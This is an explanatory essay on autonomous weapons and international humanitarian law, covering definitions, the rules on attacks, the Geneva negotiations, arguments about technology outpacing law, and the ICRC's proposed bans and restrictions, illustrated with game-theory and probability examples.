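# The race between weapons technology and international law, and whether binding limits can keep humans deciding on the use of force

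## Autonomous weapons, human control and the law that already applies

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Naval guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles work this way, as do landmines in a crude form. With better sensors, cheap drones and artificial intelligence (AI), armed forces can now use such weapons against more kinds of targets and in more kinds of places. Since 2014, diplomats have met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss whether these weapons need their own rules. Diplomats call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), while campaigners prefer "killer robots".

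Autonomous weapons already fall under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war, which limits how the parties to a conflict may fight, regardless of the technology they use. States agreed on this in 2019, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. States still dispute how far the existing rules limit autonomous weapons and how much human involvement those rules require.

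### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Most definitions of autonomous weapons describe the same mechanism. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an October 2025 position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, sets it out. After a human switches the weapon on, its sensors measure such things as heat, shape, speed, sound or radar emissions. The weapon compares the readings with a target profile, a generalised signature such as the infrared outline and speed of a type of military vehicle, and a match triggers the attack. The user has in effect chosen a description, and anything in the area that fits it may be attacked, so the user cannot know beforehand exactly what the weapon will hit, where or when.

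An autonomous weapon does not need AI. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, as well as the rapid-fire guns that defend ships against missiles and the systems on armoured vehicles that intercept incoming rockets. According to Boulanin and colleagues, armed forces want autonomous weapons because they react faster than a person can and keep working where the enemy has cut communications.

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense, because its operator watches a camera feed from a distance and decides what to fire at. Software may steer the aircraft for most of the flight, but autonomy in navigation alone does not meet the definition. The ICRC also excludes decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for a human who formally decides. Such a system may run on advanced AI and process far more data than any staff officer could read, but it applies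 no force itself.

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the Geneva body where diplomats discuss these weapons, has drafted a slightly narrower definition than the ICRC's. The December 2025 draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, describes a system that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The ICRC mentions only selecting and engaging. The extra verb could exclude some borderline weapons, such as a mine that explodes under any sufficient weight, since one can doubt whether it "identifies" anything. The word "lethal" separates the two definitions less than it seems to, because a system stays within the draft's definition even if its user employs it only to destroy objects.

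The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that the test in the final version of September 2026 is what a system "is capable of", whatever purpose its makers intended. His statement appears in a machine-generated United Nations transcript. He also called the definition a working one, so states may revise it.

### One attack, step by step

A loitering munition is a small expendable aircraft with a warhead. It circles over an area until a target appears and then dives on it. Suppose a commander launches one against the mobile radars of an enemy air-defence system. The munition has to find a radar signal and identify its source as the type of radar the commander wants to destroy. If there are several, the munition or its operator must select one. The strike follows, after approval if the mode of operation includes it. An assessment of the damage may then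 lead to another attack.

Military writers describe the human role in this sequence in terms of a "loop". A human is in the loop if they must approve each attack, on the loop if they watch and can stop it, and out of the loop if they cannot intervene in time.

| Step | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Commander chooses weapon, area and duration | The same, plus a target profile | The same, plus a target profile |
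| Find | Operator searches, often with software | Munition searches; operator watches | Munition searches |
| Identify | Operator confirms what the object is | Munition matches the profile; operator can check | Munition matches the profile |
| Select | Operator chooses the radar | Munition chooses; operator can overrule | Munition chooses |
| Approve | Operator must give the order | No order needed; operator can veto | No approval after launch |
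| Strike | Operator may still break off the dive | Operator can break it off while link and time allow | Nobody can break it off |
| Assess | Humans study the result | Humans study the result | Humans study the result later, from other sources |

With a human in the loop, the munition is not an autonomous weapon, because it cannot attack until a person approves the attack. Software may still carry out most of the steps leading up to that approval. If a decision-support system finds the radar, identifies it and puts it at the top of a list of targets, the operator's approval is the only step left before the weapon is released.

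When a human is on the loop, the attack goes ahead unless the operator objects. Control then depends on a working radio link and enough time to look and react. The ICRC reports that operators supervise almost all current autonomous weapons in real time, with mines the main exception, and that armed forces mostly use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians. When humans are out of the loop, they make all their decisions about the strike before launch.

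A munition's classification can change during a flight. Some drones have last-stage autonomy, meaning that if the radio link is lost, they can still finish an attack on a target a human has already chosen. The ICRC does not count "locking on" to a pre-defined target as autonomy in the relevant sense, because a person has already selected it. Groups of targets are harder to classify. According to the chair's statement, officers who pick out one particular enemy formation have determined a "specific group of targets". If they name only a category, such as all radars of a certain type, and the system determines which ones to attack, the system remains within the definition. Classification therefore depends on who selects the targets, and how specific a human choice must be to count depends partly on how the definition is drafted.

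### The rules on attacks

IHL regulates both weapons themselves and each use of them. A weapon is unlawful in itself if it is of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, or if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects. In the ICRC's view, an autonomous weapon falls under this ban when its user cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do, because the user would then be launching it without knowing what it will hit. A system that keeps learning after activation is the most likely to fall under the ban.

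Each attack with a weapon that passes this test must still comply with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. States wrote these rules into Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC also lists them as customary law, which binds states through general practice even if they have not joined the treaty.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering are also protected, so a person's status can change within seconds. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands, a movement that sensors might confuse with that of a soldier about to shoulder a weapon and fire. States also disagree about the white flag, which some read as surrender and others as a wish to talk. Civilians lose protection only while they take a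 direct part in hostilities, and that can depend on motive. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to help the enemy loses protection for as long as the act lasts, while one who steals them for profit remains protected.

Objects are somewhat easier. A tank, a missile or a warship is a military objective by nature. A lorry or a hotel becomes one only through its use, purpose or location, for instance while troops are riding in it or sleeping there. In either case the object must contribute effectively to military action, and its destruction must offer a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A profile built on the sonar signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to match a merchant ship. But the legal status of a utility truck depends on who is inside, and a profile built on the trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over may well match trucks of the same shape in which civilians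 are fleeing.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The attacker has to forecast both the harm and the advantage, and both change. A radar that stands in an empty field at dawn may have people queuing beside it by noon. Foreseeable indirect harm also counts, such as the effects of damage to a power supply on the people who rely on it. The advantage changes over the campaign, since destroying a radar may matter greatly before an air raid and very little after it. Lawyers have long disagreed over whether to weigh the advantage of each strike separately or of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts weighing the attack as a whole when several strikes serve one combined objective, such as defeating an air-defence system, but not when unrelated strikes happen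 to come from the same weapon.

The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that keep civilian harm low, to give warning where circumstances permit, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking military needs into account. The duty to cancel continues after the order is given, so the ICRC says instructions issued in advance are not enough by themselves. It adds that if a commander could have used another weapon that left time for a human to intervene, the rule may require that choice, and that the speed of the autonomous weapon does not excuse a failure to comply.

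How these rules apply depends on the facts at the time and place of the strike, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to make the legal judgement earlier, when activating it. The ICRC considers that the attack begins when a human activates the weapon, although it concedes that views diverge. On that reading, the commander must be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in the area and at any moment of the operation, would be lawful. A careful officer could probably make that judgement for a munition that spends ten minutes searching an empty stretch of sea for warships, but it is hard to see how anyone could make it for one that searches a city for a day.

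Some states and lawyers reject the premise that the judgement must be human. Boulanin and colleagues describe two readings of IHL. Under one, the law regulates effects, and armed forces may use any mix of people and machines as long as the results are lawful. Under the other, the law also requires evaluations by human beings. The ICRC, which holds the latter view, notes that some duties in Additional Protocol I fall expressly on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". That wording is good evidence that people carry the obligation, but it does not specify how long before the strike they may form their judgement or how far they may rely on a machine's output. Boulanin and colleagues concluded that IHL does not specify in general the type and degree of human involvement required, but that a lawful user must be able to foresee the weapon's effects, keep them within legal limits and trace them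 back to responsible people.

### Legal reviews, the Martens clause and what binds a state

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts this legal review on its own weapons, long before any attack. The review covers the normal or expected conditions of use, so approval cannot guarantee that any particular attack will be lawful. A modification that changes how the weapon functions requires a new review, and this requirement is awkward to apply to software that changes through learning.

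States outside the protocol see their duties differently. Turkey, which has not joined it, told the expert group in September 2026 that each state conducts reviews under its own obligations. The experts' December 2025 draft encouraged only a "voluntary exchange" of practices, with allowance for national security and commercial secrets. The ICRC considers reviews essential but no substitute for common limits, partly because states interpret the existing rules differently.

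The Martens clause supplements the specific rules. It is named after Friedrich Martens, the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under the version in the GGE on LAWS draft, civilians and combatants in cases not covered by a treaty remain protected by principles of international law derived from established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The absence of a treaty on a new weapon therefore does not permit its unrestricted use. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon unlawful by itself or only confirms that customary law continues to apply. Those who find it repugnant for a machine to kill a human being appeal to "public conscience", but the phrase is too vague to guide weapon design.

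A binding instrument is a treaty or protocol that creates legal obligations for the states that join it. A declaration, code of conduct or set of guidelines creates none, though it can shape military practice and may repeat rules that already bind states. This distinction is easy to miss when a diplomatic text mixes "must" and "should". Turkey, for example, accepted "must" in the 2026 text on the understanding that it reflects existing obligations and adds no new ones. States have known their main options for years. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists four in its summary of the 2020 session, namely a binding instrument, a political declaration, a non-binding compilation of existing law and good practice, and no further legal measures.

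### The convention in Geneva

These choices fall to the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The main treaty contains the general provisions, and separate protocols cover particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A binding rule on autonomous weapons could become another protocol. The convention has 128 states parties, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report, and they decide by consensus, so one objector can block what all the others want. The parties agreed by consensus to ban blinding lasers in 1995, but on landmines, frustrated states went outside the UN process to make their own treaty, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026).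 After three years of informal meetings, the parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. It is open to all parties, and other states, international organisations and campaigners may also attend. From 2024 to 2026 its task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", wording that let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text. In November 2026, Anews reports, the parties gave the group two more years and left the legal form undecided.

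Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, opened the group's last session of 2026 by warning that technological advances must not "outpace the protections" of IHL (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Many governments and the ICRC share the worry, and the ICRC wants a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Their position combines a claim about causes with a claim about remedies, which raises two questions: does the human share of the decision to use force shrink because law lags behind weapons technology, and could common binding limits stop that? Either claim could be true without the other. Human involvement might fall because of radio jamming or the speed of combat, whatever the law provides, and a treaty might still slow the fall even if slow law did not cause it.

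## The argument that technology outruns law and shrinks human decisions

The argument that weapons technology outruns the law of war has four steps. States need one another's agreement to make law but not to build weapons, so new law comes late. Meanwhile, fast combat, numerous targets, jammed radio links and the fear that a rival will go first push armed forces to leave more of each decision to machines. Each change is small and much like the last. Once a practice is routine, officers and officials accept it, so when states finally write rules, they write down what armed forces already do.

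Public statements usually include only the first and last steps of this argument. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots, no firm commitment* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged states to agree on binding rules "before it is too late", and that campaigners fear battlefield practice will otherwise shape the rules. The steps in between come largely from scholars, particularly the international relations researchers Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss.

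### Why new law comes late

A state needs money, engineers and suppliers to develop a new weapon, but any party to the Geneva convention can block a new protocol by objecting. The parties have now agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Even if they do, they will have talked for fourteen years before they have a text to adopt.

Suppliers are easier to find than they were for earlier weapons. The German research institute GIGA (2026) points out that the computer vision that lets a drone track a person also guides drones that deliver medicine. Nuclear and chemical treaties work by controlling special materials and monitoring facilities, but people can write software anywhere and send it across borders instantly. GIGA cites Iran, which built up its drone programme despite decades of sanctions by acquiring parts and expertise from the civilian sector. GIGA also argues that if one country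 restricts development, the work moves to another. That applies to companies but not to a defence ministry, which decides whether an operator must approve an attack.

Shereshevsky (2022), in *International humanitarian law-making and new military technologies*, explains the delay differently. The article considers new treaties on military technology very unlikely, largely because states possess the technology unequally and so have different interests. A state that leads in autonomous weapons has more to lose by accepting a limit than a state without them. Meyer similarly told reporters in Geneva that some countries have the power and others have the majority, according to *Países abrem caminho para acordo global sobre a regulamentação de armas autônomas*, a report on the website of the Brazilian broadcaster Jovem Pan.

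More meeting days would help if slow diplomacy were the only problem, but they will do much less if the states with the most to lose from a rule can also block it. In that case, the law lags behind technology because those states refuse to agree to limits.

States and other groups that cannot get a treaty turn to informal law-making, such as publishing interpretations of existing treaties or arguing that custom already requires what they want. Shereshevsky expects this, too, to be harder for new technology than for older disputes in the law of war. Nobody knows yet how armed forces will use the weapons, so governments are less sure where their interests lie, and accurate information is hard to obtain. This uncertainty could make agreement easier, since a government that cannot tell whether it will lead or trail has some reason to accept a limit on everyone, but the United States and Russia,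 which both develop these weapons, have not taken that view.

How late the law is also depends on which law one means. IHL already applies to autonomous weapons, so GIGA goes too far when it writes of a "regulatory vacuum" in which no binding international law governs their use. Shereshevsky cites two scholars who differ on how much IHL leaves open. Kristen Eichensehr holds that most existing rules fit most new technologies most of the time. Rebecca Crootof agrees but thinks that some aspects of autonomous weapons call for revised or entirely new rules.

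States can also legislate in advance, as they did with the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. China cited it in 2016 as a model for a protocol on autonomous weapons. Still, Denise Garcia, whom Bode and Huelss quote, is probably right that states usually react to weapons after the event.

A narrower version of the claim is easier to defend. Elliot Winter, a lecturer in international law at Newcastle University, argues in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) that the law has not caught up, particularly on who is responsible when such a weapon kills the wrong person. He also cites a dissenting view from Tim McFarland of the University of Queensland, who finds no rule in IHL that necessarily excludes some reliance on machines. If McFarland is right, the law already allows such reliance, and those who want a human decision are asking for a new rule.

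The American government accepts that technology moves quickly and concludes that states should avoid a treaty. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, which Edwards summarises, it argued that states can adopt and update non-binding rules faster than a treaty as technology and military practice change. The argument that technology outruns law therefore cannot by itself settle what form new rules should take.

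### Speed, numbers and jammed links

Slow lawmaking would take decisions away from humans only if armed forces had reasons to hand those decisions to machines. Bode and Huelss (2018) describe several such reasons in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*. A remotely supervised weapon has to send its sensor data to a person, who then has to decide and send back an order. This takes time, and an enemy can interfere with the transmission in both directions. The person may also receive more information than anyone can absorb. As early as 2001, the military writer Thomas K. Adams predicted that humans might "retain symbolic authority" while automated systems became too fast and too complex for them to follow.

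Speed and numbers together can leave an operator too little time to approve each shot. In a hypothetical attack, thirty drones fly towards a base at 50 metres per second, and radar detects them 5 kilometres away, 100 seconds before they arrive. An operator who needs 10 seconds to examine each drone and approve fire can deal with ten of them in that time. The other twenty reach the base unexamined. The estimate is optimistic, because it allows no time for the guns to fire.

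More generally, one operator can approve fire on *d* ÷ (*v* × *t*) targets, where *d* is the distance at detection, *v* the speed of the attackers and *t* the time per decision. The base can increase that number without reducing the human role. A radar that detects the drones at 15 kilometres gives the operator 300 seconds, enough to decide on all thirty, and three operators could do the same at the original distance. If the base has neither, it can shorten each decision to about three seconds, which leaves hardly any time for checks. It can also let the operator approve fire on the whole wave at once, or let the guns fire unless the operator objects. Approving fire on the whole wave is still a human decision, but the operator judges the overall situation rather than each target.

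In this example the attackers determine how much time there is to decide, whereas in a planned attack the commander does. Suppose a staff spends ten minutes on each of thirty bridges and depots. The work takes five hours, which is not much in an operation that takes days to prepare, and the targets will still be there. Speed is therefore a strong reason to automate the defence of a ship or a base, but a weak reason to automate an attack on a depot. Mobile radars and missile launchers fall in between, because they may move while the staff deliberates.

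A large number of targets can create time pressure even in planned attacks. If software proposes 300 targets a day, reviewing each for ten minutes takes 50 hours of work, more than two officers could do in a day even without sleep. But no physical constraint forces this pace on the commander, who could strike fewer targets or assign more people to check them. If an armed force says it has no time for human judgement in such a case, that is because of the pace it chose.

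Extra staff cannot solve the problem of jamming, because they cannot restore a broken link. A commander whose drones lose contact can accept that many attacks will fail or can buy drones that carry on alone. A drone that searches for a new target after losing contact takes over much more of the decision than one with only last-stage autonomy. Jamming is therefore a reason for armed forces to want weapons that work without a radio, but not a reason to let those weapons choose what to attack.

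Bode and Huelss mention cost as a further incentive. Some scholars expect autonomous weapons to be cheaper than soldiers in the long run, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs alone spent about $213 billion on medical and disability payments connected with the "War on Terror" between 2001 and 2016. But remotely piloted weapons also keep soldiers out of danger, so militaries can get much of this saving without removing the operator's approval.

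### Fear that a rival will go first

A government that would prefer to keep human approval might still drop it because it expects a rival to do so. In January 2017 the US Department of Defense announced a successful test of a swarm of 103 small drones, and the defence secretary, Ash Carter, said such innovation would keep the country "a step ahead of our adversaries". The British Ministry of Defence had complained in 2011 that its thinking lagged behind what was already technically possible. Bode and Huelss read such remarks as evidence of pressure to develop the weapons before anyone has settled the legal and political questions.

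A simple game, again with invented numbers, shows how this pressure could work. Two states each choose whether to keep or drop human approval of attacks. Each cell of the table gives State A's result first, then State B's, and higher numbers are better.

| | State B keeps approval | State B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **State A keeps approval** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State A drops approval** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

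If B keeps approval, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by dropping it. If B drops approval, A gets 1 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it. A therefore does better by dropping approval whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both drop it and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone would not help, because each state would gain by breaking it.

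Suppose that weapons without human approval cause accidents, such as attacks on the state's own troops, and that these reduce the result for a state that drops approval alone from 4 to 2.5. If B keeps approval, A now prefers to keep it too, since 3 is more than 2.5. If B drops it, A still prefers to drop it, since 2 is more than 1. Both states keeping approval and both dropping it are now stable outcomes, so A's choice depends on what it expects B to do.

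Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B keeps approval. Keeping approval is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* to A, and dropping it is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p*, so A does better by keeping approval if *p* is greater than two thirds. In this version, an agreement could work without any penalty if each state were confident enough that the other was complying. That confidence depends partly on whether anyone could detect a breach.

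The change assumes that accidents hurt only a state that drops approval alone. If accidents also lower each state's payoff by 1.5 when both have dropped approval, the 2 in the last cell becomes 0.5. Each state then does better by keeping approval whatever the other does, and neither needs a treaty to restrain it. The argument therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the weapons are to their owners.

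There is some evidence that armed forces take this danger seriously. Bode and Huelss, who generally expect the trend towards autonomy to continue, concede that control is central to military organisations and that the idea of giving it up is highly contested within them. The US military cancelled several autonomous weapons programmes after spending considerable sums on them, and one defence analyst found "a cultural disinclination to turn attack decisions over to software algorithms". Commanders also have selfish reasons, apart from the law, to keep a human in the chain, because large programs can behave in ways that none of their programmers predicted. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an incoming nuclear strike, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on. These selfish reasons are weaker for a cheap drone, whose failure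 matters little to its owner even if it badly harms civilians.

The game also assumes two equal states that watch each other, which is what people usually mean by an "arms race". GIGA uses the term and says that autonomous weapons have already been heavily deployed in Ukraine, Gaza and other conflicts. But in its own list of examples, it classifies two of the best-known drones in Ukraine, the American Switchblade and the Iranian Shahed-136, as having a human in the loop. AP cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have been used in some instances but not widely deployed.

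The spread of these weapons may be better described as uneven adoption than as a race. South Korea installed sentry robots on a guarded border, while Israel, India and Azerbaijan have all operated the Israeli Harop, a loitering munition, in very different conflicts. The right remedy depends on why states adopt the weapons. If two states dropped human approval only because they feared each other, they could solve the problem by agreeing that both will require it. But a state that wants autonomous drones because its enemy jams its radios would still want them if the enemy gave up its own.

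### Small steps

The pressures are harder to resist because armed forces usually do not have to decide openly, at a single moment, to let machines choose targets. Bode and Huelss write that technical advances in this field are often incremental and attract little political attention, and that many existing weapon platforms could arguably gain greater autonomy through a software update alone.

South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry has heat and motion sensors and an automatic firing system, so in theory it could detect, select and attack a person by itself. Bode and Huelss could not establish in 2018 how easily users could switch it to such a mode, and GIGA still lists its level of autonomy as "unclear" in 2026. The US Navy's Sea Hunter, a remotely controlled vessel for tracking submarines, became operational in late 2016. Advances in its software soon led the navy to consider missions in which it would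 fire weapons. JURIST reports that in July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected the Bullfrog, which detects and tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them. Winter treats it as fielded autonomous hardware, but a system that aims automatically may still need a person to fire it.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, has divided human supervision into five levels. At one end, people deliberate about a specific target before starting an attack. Further along, they choose from a list that a program suggests. Towards the other end, the program selects the target and gives a person limited time to veto. A person is involved at each of these levels, so an armed force can move from one to the next and still truthfully say that humans supervise its weapons.

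Official definitions can make such moves harder to notice. Under the 2012 US directive on autonomy in weapons, a weapon counts as "semi-autonomous" even if it performs many functions of an attack itself, so long as a human operator has selected the individual targets or specific target groups. Critics object that the directive hardly explains what "selecting" means, although the distinction depends on it. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence described an autonomous system as one capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction". Bode and Huelss suggest that such a demanding definition leaves out the problems posed by simpler weapons that are much closer to use.

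Small steps do not have to continue in the same direction, as the cancelled American programmes show. Some also matter more than others, even when they take the same amount of engineering. Replacing required approval with a veto may take only a change to one software setting, but an operator who hesitates or looks away then lets the attack proceed instead of delaying it. States could draw a legal line between approval and veto, but it would be hard to police because the setting is easy to change.

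### How practice becomes a standard

Most research on international norms looks at public debate, where campaigners persuade governments to negotiate norms that armed forces then put into practice. Bode and Huelss argue that practice can also shape norms. They define a norm as a standard of appropriateness and distinguish two types. Fundamental norms, such as human rights or limits on the use of force, express what is right according to the law and public opinion. Procedural norms, such as efficiency, obedience to orders or defeating the enemy, express what an organisation considers suitable for its work.

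On this account, an armed force first adopts a way of using a weapon because it works. Training and repetition make it normal, and other armed forces copy it to avoid falling behind. Officials then defend it in public, for example by pointing out that it protects their own soldiers, and a method adopted for its usefulness begins to look right. By the time diplomats discuss a fundamental norm such as human control, they may take its meaning from what operators already do. Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, applies the idea to how weapons are designed and operated and how personnel are trained, and argues that these practices have already shaped how states think about human control. Ruigrok (2026), in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, written for the European Research Council, describes Bode's research project AUTONORMS, which examines the same question.

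The main example in the 2018 article is the American use of armed drones against suspected terrorists. The strikes spared American troops and seemed precise, and 75 per cent of American voters approved of them in a 2013 poll, but many lawyers continued to dispute whether they were legal. Bode and Huelss argue that the practice created a status quo that is difficult to challenge and that other states can use to their own advantage. They do not claim that it became customary law, which requires widespread state practice and a belief that the law demands or permits it.

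The example only partly supports the theory. Human pilots controlled those drones, and the poll cannot show whether people approved because the strikes had become routine or because they feared terrorism. The article outlines a research programme and does not measure how opinions changed.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms*, a later book, Bode and Huelss examine a closer case, air-defence systems, which have had autonomous features for decades. They conclude that these systems have already changed norms on the use of force step by step, by setting emerging standards for what counts as meaningful human control. Another possible explanation is that states accept automatic fire against missiles because they have judged it reasonable where the targets are objects, time is short and few civilians are near. If so, acceptance of a ship's missile defence need not spread to a drone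 that hunts people in a town. If looser supervision did spread from air defence to attacks on people, that would be good evidence for Bode and Huelss's explanation.

Bode and Huelss (2017) cite an older precedent from the computer scientist Herbert Lin, who observed that unrestricted submarine warfare in the Second World War undermined norms that states had agreed on. This is good evidence that conduct in war can weaken a rule. It fits less well with the idea of small, unnoticed steps, because navies sank merchant ships openly.

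The last part of the argument is that law that arrives late only ratifies existing practice. A government can easily accept a rule that describes what its armed forces already do, and Turkey's acceptance of "must" in the 2026 text fits this pattern. *How will international humanitarian law develop in the future?* considers the option of adapting the law to how belligerents actually behave. It allows that this may be satisfactory from a normative point of view but finds it unsatisfactory for the people affected by armed conflict.

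Law can still restrict a practice that is already established. Bode and Huelss themselves note that comprehensive regulation and stigma followed the use of chemical weapons in the First World War and nuclear weapons in the Second. Practice can also produce restraint. The ICRC reports that almost all current autonomous weapons are supervised in real time. If routine practice creates norms, this supervision does too, and armed forces could comply with a treaty requiring it more easily now than after they had abandoned it.

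## The case for a binding treaty

Supporters of a treaty want to write this restraint into law while it lasts. The ICRC bases its proposals largely on what armed forces do today and argues that limits work best if states agree on them before other uses spread. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people, so a ban on such attacks would still come early.

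The Stop Killer Robots campaign's briefing *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. Fourteen states, most of them Latin American, submitted a draft protocol in 2023 (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2023). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states proposed formal negotiations before the November 2026 conference.

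The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called for a treaty in 2023 and again in August 2026. They are not seeking a blanket ban, according to Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). Under the ICRC's proposed rules, for example, a ship could keep its automatic missile defence.

### Judging every strike in advance

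An officer who orders a guided bomb onto a bridge has one strike to judge and can find out who is nearby. The ICRC reads the law as requiring an officer who activates an autonomous weapon to judge every strike it could carry out and to allow for foreseeable changes, such as a road filling with refugees after a bombardment.

The ICRC derives strict limits on targets, places and times from the existing duty to judge attacks. Every additional type of target, square kilometre or hour adds possible strikes, and an officer can assess them all only if there are few. The officer must also understand the weapon well enough to know how darkness, weather or enemy deception will affect its sensors. Swarms are especially difficult because the machines interact, and people can predict their joint behaviour only as a range of probabilities. The ICRC doubts that a commander could direct such a swarm lawfully.

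The strength of the argument depends on how literally one reads "every". No commander can promise that a shell will never go astray, and the law does not require such a promise. Elsewhere, the ICRC itself asks only for "a reasonable degree of certainty" about a weapon's effects. Even states that think IHL regulates only results could accept that standard, since their commanders must also foresee the results before they launch. The case for limits therefore does not depend entirely on the disputed claim that a human must make each legal judgement. But the argument leaves open how small the risk of an unlawful strike must be.

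### Two bans and a set of restrictions

The ICRC, the UN human rights office and the main campaign groups propose a two-tier treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the others.

One ban would cover unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose functioning and effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon may be unpredictable because of its design, for example if its software keeps learning after activation, or because of the circumstances, since a munition that is predictable over a desert could be unpredictable over a town. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, would ban systems that humans cannot "fully" understand, predict, explain or control, according to Anews' *UN rights chief urges binding treaty on autonomous weapons before too late* (2026). "Fully" is a much stricter standard than the ICRC's "sufficiently". Engineers cannot fully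 explain the output of most modern image-recognition software, so his ban might cover nearly every weapon that uses it.

The other ban would cover anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those that target people directly. The draft clause in the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) applies to any weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile otherwise represents a person. Because the clause depends on what triggers the weapon, it does not cover a munition that recognises tanks, even though the munition kills the crew.

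The legal reason for this ban is that a profile cannot capture every sign of a wound or a surrender. The ICRC adds that a swarm that cannot recognise surrender or unconsciousness would probably go on striking soldiers already out of the fight, and might leave none alive. IHL forbids armed forces to fight on the basis that there will be no survivors, which lawyers call denial of quarter.

This does not prove that every such weapon breaks existing law. The ICRC says only that it can hardly envisage realistic combat in which using them against people would not carry a significant risk of violations. A state could answer that it would use them only against a trench during an assault, although the trench may also hold wounded soldiers, whom the law protects. The ICRC's fallback argument is that states have often banned weapons that the general rules did not forbid in every case, because they judged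 the danger too great for the military benefit. On that view, existing law supports a ban but does not require one, so adopting it is a policy choice.

For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes a combination of restrictions:

- targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships
- limits on how long the weapon operates and over how large an area
- a limit on scale, including the number of attacks it can make
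- use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects
- supervision by a person who can step in and switch the weapon off in time, as far as feasible, and otherwise a mechanism that destroys or disables it

The restriction to military objectives by nature would constrain armed forces less than it may seem to. A commander can still destroy a bridge or a depot by choosing it by its location and sending an ordinary guided weapon. The main loss would be mobile targets that are military only through their use, such as requisitioned lorries carrying troops, which are also the hardest for a sensor to distinguish from civilian vehicles.

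### One munition over one road

A hypothetical example shows how the restrictions work together. A commander sends a loitering munition with one warhead to watch a road for enemy tanks. Thirty civilian vehicles an hour use the road, and the sensor mistakes one in a hundred of them for a tank. If no tank appears first, the chance that the munition attacks a civilian vehicle is 1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *e* is the error rate per vehicle and *n* the number of vehicles that pass.

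Five vehicles pass in ten minutes, and the chance is about 5 per cent. In six hours, 180 pass and the chance rises to about 84 per cent, although the weapon and its error rate are the same. The table shows how the chance changes when the commander loosens or tightens one condition at a time.

| Conditions | Ten minutes | Six hours |
|---|---|---|
| One open road, profile of tanks only | 5% | 84% |
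| Three such roads instead of one | 14% | over 99% |
| Profile of a lorry type that makes up one in five civilian vehicles | 67% | almost 100% |
| Barriers keep out nine in ten civilian vehicles | 0.5% | 16.5% |
| An operator stops nine in ten wrong attacks | 0.5% | 16.5% |
| Barriers and operator together | 0.05% | 1.8% |

The type of target makes the largest difference over ten minutes. Even a perfect sensor would not stop a munition using the lorry profile from attacking a civilian, because the profile fits civilian lorries as well as military ones.

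A limit on the number of attacks caps the damage from mistakes, though it does not make the first mistake less likely. A single warhead can hit at most one wrong vehicle, whereas a group of ten munitions over the same road for six hours would on average misidentify 1.8 vehicles as tanks and could attack all of them.

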